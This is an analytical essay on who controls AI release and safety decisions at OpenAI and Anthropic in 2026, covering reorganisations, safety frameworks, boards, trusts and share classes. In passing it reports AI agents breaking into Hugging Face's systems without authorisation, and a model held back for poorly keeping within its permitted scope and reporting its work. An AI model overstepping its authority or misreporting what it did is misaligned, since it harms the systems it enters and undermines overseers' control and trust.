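The approvers mostly stayed the same, and Slashdot reports that Amodei and the board approved the revision unanimously. The board and the trust lost advance notice of ordinary decisions but gained a veto over decisions that rely on comparisons with other developers. The trust previously had only a right to be consulted on changes to the policy. If anything, formal power moved slightly towards the people who oversee the executives.

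The revision is therefore poor evidence of a transfer of control. The company changed its written standard on a single day and explained why, so the revision doesn't quite fit the gradual drift that Vaughan described either. Drift may have come first, and the new text may have recorded what the leadership already believed. City AM mentions reports that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left earlier that year partly because of changes to the safety policy. If the people most opposed to a change leave, those who remain will be more comfortable with it on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

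Anthropic might also say that its tolerance for risk hadn't changed, only its view of which risk to measure. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone cause a disaster, but withholding it would reduce the overall chance of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points, because most people who would misuse it could use a rival's model instead. A 0.5% limit would block the release if it applied to the risk from the model itself, but allow it if it applied only to the risk the release adds. Under the second rule, a company can keep releasing models while the total danger grows, as long as its rivals are releasing them too.

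*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, worded differently, that required at least security against theft by states. On a natural reading, Anthropic would have needed that security before training or deploying such a model, unless it used the footnote. The newer policy requires a delay only in the two competitive situations.

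On November 30, Amodei nevertheless postponed pretraining of the next model from November to January to strengthen security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his aim as "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and he said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research.

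The same chief executive loosened the written policy in February and acted more strictly than it required in November, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. This counts against the idea that competition and revenue push only toward looser safety. But the old policy might have required the delay, whereas the new one left it to him, and he could presumably end it.

### A test for drift and transfer

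Both explanations fit into one inequality. Let *r* be the risk that a release carries in the judgment of whoever decides, and let *t* be the highest risk that this person will accept. The release goes ahead if

*r* < *t*.

Drift raises *t* while the same person decides. A transfer gives the decision to someone else, whose *t* may have been higher all along.

At Brackley, testers got past the safeguards on both B4 and B5 in 8% of attempts. Suppose the safety panel held back B4 because it accepted at most 5% at the time. B5 could then be released either because the panel now accepts up to 10%, or because the decision now belongs to the head of research, who has always accepted up to 10%. The release looks the same in both cases, but the panel still objects only in the second.

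One also has to check that *r* hasn't changed, and competent people can disagree about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The definition of that threshold also changed in July, when Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. The new definition may well be better, but decisions made before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

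#### Twenty launches before and after

Suppose Brackley has records of twenty proposed launches before a reorganisation and twenty after it, with a similar mix of risks in each set. In the first period, safety staff object to ten launches, and Brackley upholds eight of the objections by delaying the launch or changing it to meet the concern. The second period could go one of two ways.

| | Launches | Objections | Upheld | Share upheld |
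|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| After, if the staff's standards moved | 20 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| After, if the staff's power moved | 20 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

If the staff object to only four launches and win three times, which is as close to four fifths as four objections allow, Brackley takes them as seriously as before, and they have become easier to satisfy. If they still object to ten and win twice, their standards have held, but most of their objections no longer stop a launch.

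Someone who counted only successful objections would see them fall from eight to three in one case and from eight to two in the other, and could hardly tell the two cases apart. The useful information is in the failed objections, which companies have little reason to publish.

Interpreting the last row requires knowing whether the staff held a real veto or only gave advice. If they only gave advice, a chief executive who always had the final say might uphold fewer objections because she has come to accept more risk. Her priorities would have drifted and the staff would have lost influence, but the decision would still belong to her. If the staff held a real veto, her change of mind couldn't produce that row by itself, because their objections would still have stopped the launches.

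#### When staff stop objecting

The test also assumes that people object whenever they disagree. But objecting uses up time and goodwill, so people who expect to lose may stay silent. Similarly, a product group may not propose something it expects a panel to veto.

Suppose a member of Brackley's safety staff gains 10 from a successful objection and loses 3 by making any objection, successful or not. With an 80% chance of success, the average gain is 8, so objecting is worthwhile. If the head of research takes over and the chance falls to 20%, the average gain is 2, which is less than the 3 lost. The staff will then object only to the few launches so alarming that even the head of research would agree to wait. They may object to four and win three. In the table, this pattern indicates a change in standards, even though the staff's standards are the same and they have lost most of their power.

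A fall in objections therefore shows drift less reliably than a fall in successful objections shows lost power. Brackley could get better evidence by asking the safety staff to rate each launch privately, before they know who will decide and without having to object. If the ratings stay as severe as before while the objections disappear, the staff have given up. Brackley could also give them the evidence from an old launch with the names removed. If they would now approve a launch they once opposed, their standards have moved. They might recognise the case, though, and remember which answer was expected of them.

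#### Very few launches

An AI developer makes only a few major launches a year, and safety staff won't contest them all. Suppose the staff contest three launches after the reorganisation and still have an 80% chance of winning each dispute, as they did before. The chance that they lose all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that they win exactly one is 3 × 0.8 × 0.2², or 9.6%. So even with no change in their power, they will win one or none about 10% of the time.

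That chance matters, especially when observers are watching several companies at once, because about one in ten companies where nothing has changed would show this result. Three launches still provide some evidence. If the staff's real chance of success had fallen to 20%, they would win one or none of the three about 90% of the time, so the result is between eight and nine times as likely after such a loss of power as without one. Someone who initially put the chance of this loss at one in five should now put it at about two in three.

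Ten contested launches are much more informative. If the true rate were known to be 80%, two or fewer wins out of ten would happen by chance about once in 13,000 times. This overstates the evidence, because the 80% comes from only ten objections and may have been a lucky run. A fairer calculation assumes that the chance of success was the same in both periods. In that case, if ten of the twenty objections succeeded, eight or more of those wins would fall in the earlier period about once in 87 times. This figure still overstates the evidence if the disputes were not independent. Several objections about the same weakness, decided by the same person in the same month, are closer to one dispute than to several.

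### A sudden break

When there are few disputes to count, their dates can help distinguish drift from a transfer of decision rights. Gradual drift should show up as a slow decline in the objections staff make or in the share the chief executive upholds. A transfer happens at a particular time, so the share upheld should be roughly steady, then fall and stay low. If Brackley's staff win about 80% of their disputes for two years and about 20% from the month in which the head of research takes charge of releases, drift could explain the fall, but it would also have to account for the timing.

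If a shift in priorities was equally likely to cause the fall in any of eight quarters, there was a one in eight chance that the fall would come in the quarter of the reorganisation. A transfer that took effect at the reorganisation would almost certainly cause it in that quarter. The match in timing can therefore multiply the odds of a transfer relative to drift by up to eight, but only if the observer picked the reorganisation as the likely date before looking at the disputes. AI developers have so many departures, funding rounds and new reporting lines that someone who starts with the fall will nearly always find a possible cause around the same time.

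A reorganisation may also happen in the same month as a rival's launch, which could make everyone less patient with safety objections. Decisions that the reorganisation didn't affect can help distinguish the two causes. For example, the head of research might take over disputes about misuse but not about security. If the security staff still win as often as before, a general loss of patience is a poor explanation. If the share of successful objections was already falling before the reorganisation, the leadership may have changed its priorities first and then rearranged the company to suit them.

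A new written standard can also cause a sudden break. A chart of Anthropic's decisions around February 2026 might show a jump as sharp as any reorganisation could cause, even though the same two posts had the final say throughout.

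## Did OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation move safety decisions to its research leaders?

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive. Its Preparedness Framework still left the final decision on a release to the chief executive or a delegate, as it had since 2023. The move gave research leaders authority over the people who assess risk, but the public evidence doesn't show that they gained the power to approve a release.

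### The changes in July and August

At the start of 2026, OpenAI had a separate post for the gravest risks, the Head of Preparedness. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the role, and Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, lists this post separately from the Head of Safety Systems and lets the holder of either propose changes to the framework.

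Wired reported on July 10 that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving after a reorganisation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes the reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

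The new reporting line came before Heidecke's departure, so the departure can't explain it. The reorganisation may explain his departure, though he could have had other reasons. The change may also be smaller than it looks. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted it as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If that count is right, Heidecke may already have reported to a research lead for part of his time in the job.

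In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI called this "streamlining", according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. On August 18 OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

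### Is there still a Preparedness team?

OpenAI and the Financial Times agree on most of the facts. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, and the newspaper had described much the same division of work. The two disagree about whether these people still form a team.

The number of articles on each side doesn't help settle the question, because they rest on one newspaper's report and one company's statement. Dent and Constantin both relied on the Financial Times, and the denial in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) is word for word the one Constantin received. The report and the statement could both be right. If the staff now work in three groups with separate priorities, an employee could reasonably say that the team no longer exists, and a spokesperson could as reasonably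 say that it does, because its people and their duties remain. It would be more useful to know whether the three groups share a budget and whether anyone below Jain is responsible for comparing their findings.

One would expect that person to be the Head of Preparedness. In July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the company still had one, but OpenAI named only Jain when it described the new arrangement in August. Scandinaro may have kept the post, with the subject leads reporting to Jain through him. He may instead have kept the title with narrower duties, or the post may no longer exist. The Frontier Governance Framework offers a partial check because it names the post and OpenAI promised to publish material changes in a changelog within 30 days, though OpenAI might not consider the loss of one post material.

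In July Jain was filling in while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. In August a spokesperson called her "our head of safety", and in late September an AFP report, carried in Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, gave her title as head of safety systems, without "interim". She has probably got the job permanently, although titles in the press are weaker evidence than an announcement. If she was still a candidate in August, she had another reason to avoid quarrels with Glaese and Chen while OpenAI was deciding what to do about Astra.

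### For and against putting safety under research

Chen told Wired that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The reason he gave in his memo was that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and release cycles had become much shorter. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* sets out the underlying argument that a safety team brought in at the end can identify problems, but by then other people have made many of the decisions that shaped the model.

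Astra offers some support for this. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities from test results only a few days old, and announced the pause in some internal work the next day, August 7. A company can react that quickly only if people test its models during development and the staff running the work listen to them.

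But Chen promised a role in shaping decisions, not a veto. Early advice may well be more useful than a late veto that nobody dares to use, since it can change a model before anyone is committed to a launch date. It is much less useful when the research leaders disagree with it. Tom's Guide also presents the argument that an independent team can act as a counterweight to people whose job is to make models more capable. Chen's reason for the change, that models are coming out faster, makes this worry more serious, because each delay then hurts the research division more, and that division now supervises the people most likely to ask for one.

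Constantin had a different objection, that "no single team now holds the whole picture". She wrote this before OpenAI had replied, and her publication later conceded that it should have sought comment first. OpenAI's reply answers only part of the objection. If each of the three subject leads would accept a 1% chance of disaster from their own subject, all three could approve the same model even though its total risk was close to 3%. Under the arrangement OpenAI described, Jain is responsible for noticing this. She presumably has many other duties, since the job also covered model alignment and the reward systems used in training when Heidecke held it.

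Some risks also span more than one subject. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems because they had the skill and were willing to act without authorisation. A cyber lead might measure only the skill, and an alignment researcher only the willingness to stay within instructions. The reorganisation may have helped here, because Glaese now oversees both kinds of work and can combine the results. The critics' point still partly holds, since she reports to the head of research.

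### Preparing the evidence and approving the release

People arguing about the reorganisation often confuse the power to prepare the evidence on a model's risks with the power to approve its release, which a different group holds.

| Step | Before July 2026 | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for severe risks | Preparedness team | Subject leads, whether or not they form a team |
| Manage the safety staff | Heidecke as head of safety systems; Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness | Jain, under Glaese and Chen; Scandinaro's role is unclear |
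| Recommend safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Approve or reject | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate |
| Oversee | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Board's Safety and Security Committee |

The visible changes all concern the preparation of evidence. Neither Heidecke nor the Preparedness team had a published power to block a release, so the reorganisation could not have taken one away. If Chen can now overrule the head of safety on what the test results mean, research has gained real authority, but he still cannot approve the model, which is the next step.

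Whoever prepares the evidence can still largely determine the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for whether the model had reached the critical level in biology. In one, Astra had to predict how well variants of a virus's outer shell would package. It scored 0.528, below the provisional threshold of 0.600 that OpenAI had set with advice from internal and outside experts. Astra also fell short on the other three tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as critical in biology.

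With a threshold of 0.5, Astra would have passed one of the four. That alone might not have changed the conclusion, because OpenAI weighs its evidence as a whole, but it would have made the decision harder for the advisers and the chief executive. Nothing suggests that anyone picked 0.600 for convenience, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, had scored almost the same as Astra. Still, whoever sets such a threshold has some authority over the release without a formal right to decide it.

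Outside testers limit this authority. The system card includes results from SecureBio on biology, from Irregular on hacking and from the UK's AI Security Institute on how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But according to Thanh Niên, a study published by the UK institute on September 28 found that Astra strayed from safety rules more often than Sol. Different tests can give different results without anyone being at fault. Still, a chief executive who saw only OpenAI's result would think better of Astra than one who saw only the institute's, and under the new structure OpenAI's own results reach the chief executive through the research side.

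### Four views of the same facts

If written powers show who decides, the reorganisation moved no safety decisions, because the OpenAI framework gives each body the same role as before. But its use of the word "delegate" means Altman could hand release decisions to Chen or Glaese in a short email without contradicting the framework.

The text also allows for research leaders gaining new powers without taking existing ones from anyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. "May" could mean that the group doesn't review easy cases. It could also mean that staff under Glaese decide most of these questions themselves, including some about internal use that previously needed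 nobody's approval.

Judging by appointments and reporting lines, research gained a good deal of influence. The head of safety now works two levels below the chief research officer, who announced the arrangement. The departures add less support for this conclusion than they seem to, because safety staff were not the only ones leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Heidecke, the ethics head Chloé Bakalar, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. But the chief revenue officer was also leaving, and the former chief operating officer had left shortly before. Glaese was already head of alignment, which also complicates the case for a research takeover.

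The record of stops suggests that safety decisions did not move to research leaders. OpenAI paused training, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, and delayed Astra, then in September dropped the release of an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Research leaders who had taken control of safety in order to ship faster would be unlikely to start with these decisions. But they had just seen their own agents attack another company, and they may have wanted to stop as much as anyone in safety did.

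GPT-6.1 is the most interesting of these cases because Jain gave the reasons for the decision. She said the model wasn't yet good enough at keeping within its permitted scope and authority, or at telling users what work it had done. This suggests she was close to the decision, though she may have been explaining one that someone else made. AFP's report came a day after the UK institute's study of Astra, so outside criticism may also have contributed. If Chen or Glaese wanted to release GPT-6.1 and Jain stopped them, she has a real veto, whatever the organisation chart shows. If all three agreed, the case doesn't show whether she has one.

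If priorities drifted, the reorganisation may be irrelevant, since Altman had the final say both before and after it. Most of what OpenAI has done since July suggests that he has become more cautious, or that events have made him so. The company now asks for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and for stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. It says these requirements slow its releases.

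Some evidence also points to a less welcome shift. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they had acted within the company's norms, that those norms are now shifting, and that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in this account. Their complaint is mainly about contact with outside safety organisations, and they don't describe anyone overruling them on a release. But if they are right about the fear, fewer objections will reach the advisory group.

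They sent the letter to the board committee, the advisory group and the Mission Advisory Council because these "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Three months after the reorganisation, people who had worked inside the new structure still thought these were the bodies to appeal to. That is modest evidence that formal authority had not moved, but it doesn't show that an appeal would succeed.

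### Records that would settle it

The framework doesn't name the advisory group's members, but comparing its membership in June and September would show whether research gained control of the recommendation as well as the evidence. If Heidecke and Scandinaro had seats that people from Chen's division now fill, the advisers may have become less likely to oppose him.

Signatures on capability findings would show who makes the final judgment on the evidence. OpenAI has published the findings in great detail but has not identified who made that judgment. The August 7 announcement lists "OpenAI" as its author, and the Astra system card reads "we determined that Astra reaches the Critical level in Cybersecurity capability". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has separate sections on the tests for each level of capability. Adding a name and a date to each finding would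 take little space. If the name changed from Scandinaro's to Glaese's, we would know that the judgment had moved up to a research executive, and roughly when.

Recommendations that the leadership rejected would be even more informative, because in those cases the advisers and the decision-maker disagreed. OpenAI has announced several stops since July without publishing the advice that preceded them. Suppose the advisory group recommended another month of testing for a model and Chen, acting for Altman, refused. That refusal would be better evidence that safety decisions had moved to the research leaders than all of the summer's changes in job titles, provided Altman had decided such cases himself before July.

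A count of the matters that went to the board committee would help to interpret the other evidence. If the number fell after July while OpenAI kept launching models at the same rate, Glaese's organisation might be settling disputes that used to go to the committee, or there might be fewer disputes. The count would also have to cover internal use, because the new reviews apply there. In November the company said only that the committee oversees its determinations.

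That month OpenAI also gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal material, but the access was for studying its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists questions such as whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. The assessors could still come across a dispute over a release, but they are not well placed to follow it up. Only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

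The simplest record for OpenAI to publish would be a statement of whether Altman has delegated the final decision and, if so, for which releases, to whom and since when. If he delegated release decisions to Chen in July, control moved to research that month. If he has delegated nothing, the research leaders still need his approval, even if their own staff supply much of the evidence he sees.

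## Who has the final say at Anthropic: trustees, founders or executives?

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, decide whether to release a model. Both kept that authority in 2026, but there were changes among the people who can replace or overrule them. Outside trustees gained a majority of the board in April, one of their directors resigned in May, and the company's seven co-founders gained a controlling vote on most shareholder decisions in November.

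### From the trustees to a release

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the board chooses and supervises the chief executive. Trustees who object to a release therefore usually have to work through the directors.

Suppose the executives approve a model on Monday for release on Friday, and the trustees consider it too dangerous. The trustees can't cancel the launch themselves. They can urge their elected directors to act, and a majority of the board could order Amodei to wait, or dismiss him. If those directors decline, the trustees can remove them and elect others, but are unlikely to find willing replacements by Friday. They may also hear about the release too late, because for ordinary decisions the executives now have to inform the board and the trust only afterward.

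The trustees' most direct control over a release is the veto they gained in February 2026, which covers only releases justified largely by the risks from other developers' models. The board could weaken or remove that veto, because it can amend the framework after only consulting the trust. The trustees' main protection against such an amendment is their power to replace directors.

### How the trustees got their majority

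Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021. In 2023 it created Class T, a class of stock only the trust can hold. Anthropic explained then that directors of an ordinary company answer only to stockholders, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public's interests against profit, but that legal form gives the public no way to make them do so. The trust was Anthropic's attempt to fix this by giving a vote on directors to people with no money at stake. The company's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees choose their successors, who serve one-year terms.

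The trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

The trust was slow to use its rights to appoint directors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a close reading of the company's charter, found that one funding milestone was $6 billion, and by November 2024 Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion. Yet trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust had then filled four of the board's seven seats.

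The trustees may have struggled to find candidates or seen no urgency. But the charter also left it to the board to determine whether the company had reached the milestone, so directors who stood to lose their majority had some control over the timing. If written powers count, the change happened when the trust gained the right to appoint a majority, but if only powers in use count, it happened in April 2026, probably more than a year later.

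The trust's appointees soon lost their majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the charter. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have decided any safety question that split the board evenly. He could not have used this casting vote where he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would probably have left him in his job anyway. For at least four months, the trust's failure to fill one seat gave Amodei more power over the board than the trust's design suggests.

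In earlier versions of the charter, loops notes, certain matters listed in a confidential agreement needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of all directors. A trust majority of three directors out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%) would have fallen short of that threshold. The September 2026 charter no longer contains this rule, although an unpublished agreement with investors may give their director similar powers.

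### The five classes of stock

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1 (Fortune, 2026), published its prospectus on October 26, and amended it on November 2 to add third-quarter results. The company sold shares at $83 each before trading began on Nasdaq on November 19 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

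Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October prospectus, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, the Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
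| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

"General votes" are votes on matters put to all stockholders, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders' 50.1% is a share of these votes, while the trust's majority is a share of board seats, so neither group can outvote the other in the other's elections.

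The founders' share was new. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no founder share and a later one added it. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* also reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' individual holdings of Class A stock, which total about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 13% of the company at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with less than 3%, but with the Class F share they would still have a majority of general votes.

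In September Anthropic converted the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into a single share. This did not change the trust's power, because it owned all the Class T stock before and after.

### Who decides three questions

Only the trustees elect a Class T director. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four current trustees: global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair), national security expert Richard Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat is empty. The founders have no vote on Class T directors, however large their share of general votes. But loops points out that the trust appears to be party to an unpublished voting agreement that could oblige it to appoint directors in certain ways.

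The founders normally decide who fills the other three seats, including Amodei's own. Each founder who remains in the Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven votes are enough. Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, need at least two other founders to vote with them to win.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A candidate with 60% of the Class A votes would then get 60% of the Class F votes too, and win. In that case, public investors decide, though the founders still vote their own Class A shares.

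This arrangement has no fixed end date, but it lapses once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for outsiders to replace the directors quickly.

The chief executive and the officer decide the third question, whether to release a model. Neither the trustees nor the founders as a group take part in an ordinary release. Amodei takes part in two of the three decisions. He votes as a founder on who fills some of the board seats, and as chief executive he decides on releases under that board's supervision. That mixes the management and the control of the same decisions, which Fama and Jensen expected organisations to avoid. The trust's four seats keep the two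 apart.

### How stockholders could overrule the trust

From the start, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions the company described in 2023. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained more board seats, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections over time and expected the stakes to grow.

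The Financial Times later reported a threshold of 85% of voting power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause with the same figure from an older version of the charter. The clause could be met either by a vote of 85% of general voting power, excluding the trust's own stock, or by a combination of separate votes, including 75% of most of the voting preferred stock, the kind that investors buy in funding rounds. The post expresses doubt that this was the failsafe Anthropic had described and suggests that the real one might be in the trust agreement. loops came to much the same view of the September 2026 charter, under which converting the trust's share into ordinary stock requires the trust's own consent. Any way to overrule unwilling trustees would then have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

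After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Earlier in the year, people had worried about investors instead.

The 85% threshold once required broad agreement among investors. If 85% of general votes were still enough, the founders' Class F share would now give them a veto, because even unanimous public investors would have only 49.9% without them. The founders would supply 50.1 points and need another 34.9 from Class A, or about 70% of all Class A votes. The 85% rule may no longer apply after the listing, however, since Mowshowitz describes a route through the employees. The exact vote required depends on the charter and trust agreement now in force.

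If he is right, nearly all the people who can overrule the trust work for the company it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic would have given its employees a formal role in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where employees who wanted Altman back could only threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees own stock and could lose a lot of money if a launch were delayed, a risk the trustees don't share. But the founders would also need the employees' agreement, so they could not remove an inconvenient trust by themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' stock as carrying votes on "specified protections", which suggests that Anthropic may have intended those votes partly as a safeguard.

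### Is the trust a real check?

The best argument that the trust has the final say is based on the power to dismiss. Four directors can replace the chief executive, and ordinarily only the trust can remove the four directors it elects. The trust's share does not expire. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. When Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic described it as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

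*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, raised the main doubts. A supermajority of stockholders could change the trust, but nobody outside Anthropic knew how large it had to be. The trust's designers had also written that groups of stockholders who held enough stock for long enough could enforce the trust agreement. The post left open what this meant in practice. Enforcement could be a harmless way to make sure trustees follow the rules, since a trust with no beneficiaries needs somebody to do so, but it could also let investors threaten trustees with a lawsuit.

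How serious the first doubt is depends on who would have to agree to overrule the trust. The trust would have had little real independence if three large investors could easily have done so, but if nearly every stockholder had to agree, the trustees could have defied any one of them. The listing weakened the doubt about Amazon and Google, because their Class N stock carries no general votes. It strengthened the doubt about the founders, who agree with one another more often than investors do and now vote as a block.

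Anthropic argues that founder control will protect its mission from the stock market. In its prospectus, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Public investors might well punish a company for holding back a profitable model, but the founders can ignore them. Because seven people share the vote, power is also less concentrated than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds it. But founder control protects only against outside pressure. If the founders become less careful, whether because of competition or because they believe they can be trusted with more risk, public investors can't stop them, and perhaps only the trust can.

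#### The power to choose directors and the power to manage

Anthropic's trust can elect most of the board but may still have little say in what the company does. In 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had elected a majority (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Popular AI reports that the prospectus also expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so they influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice.

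NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that it can't, because the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. This limit is real but easy to exaggerate, since the trust could elect four directors who had already decided to dismiss him. Shareholders of ordinary companies usually can't fire a chief executive directly either, but people don't conclude that they are powerless. Acting through directors mainly adds delay, which matters a lot for a single release and much less for who runs the company in two years.

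TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent a weekend in November 2023 assuring investors and customers that what had just happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. He had a point, because Anthropic's directors must take shareholders' financial interests into account, which makes a sudden dismissal harder to justify, while OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. But when TheWrap asked Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, she thought the same thing could happen there.

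Hadfield seems to be right about the formal powers. With all four of its seats filled, the trust could have a chief executive dismissed by directors he had no part in choosing. The founders could not vote those directors out. They could only try to overrule the trust with the employees' help or, as at OpenAI, threaten to leave together. After what happened to OpenAI's board, Anthropic's directors would presumably expect that threat and might never hold a vote to dismiss him.

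### The trust and actual decisions

The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit its release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. This is the most specific sign of their influence on a release, but it doesn't establish how much power they have. Amodei may have planned a wide release and changed his mind because the trustees could replace the directors above him. He may have found their arguments persuasive, in which case they acted as advisers. Or he may already have wanted a limited release. In the exchange that Mowshowitz describes, Amodei later counted the delay of Mythos among Anthropic's own costly choices. That fits the last two explanations slightly better but doesn't exclude the first.

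Applying Dahl's test would require some idea of what Anthropic would have done without the trustees' encouragement. The best evidence would be the release plan from just before the trustees gave their view. If that plan already limited access to Mythos, their encouragement changed little. If Anthropic added the limits the following week, over the objections of people who wanted to sell the model more widely, the trustees had real influence, whatever formal powers they lack according to the prospectus.

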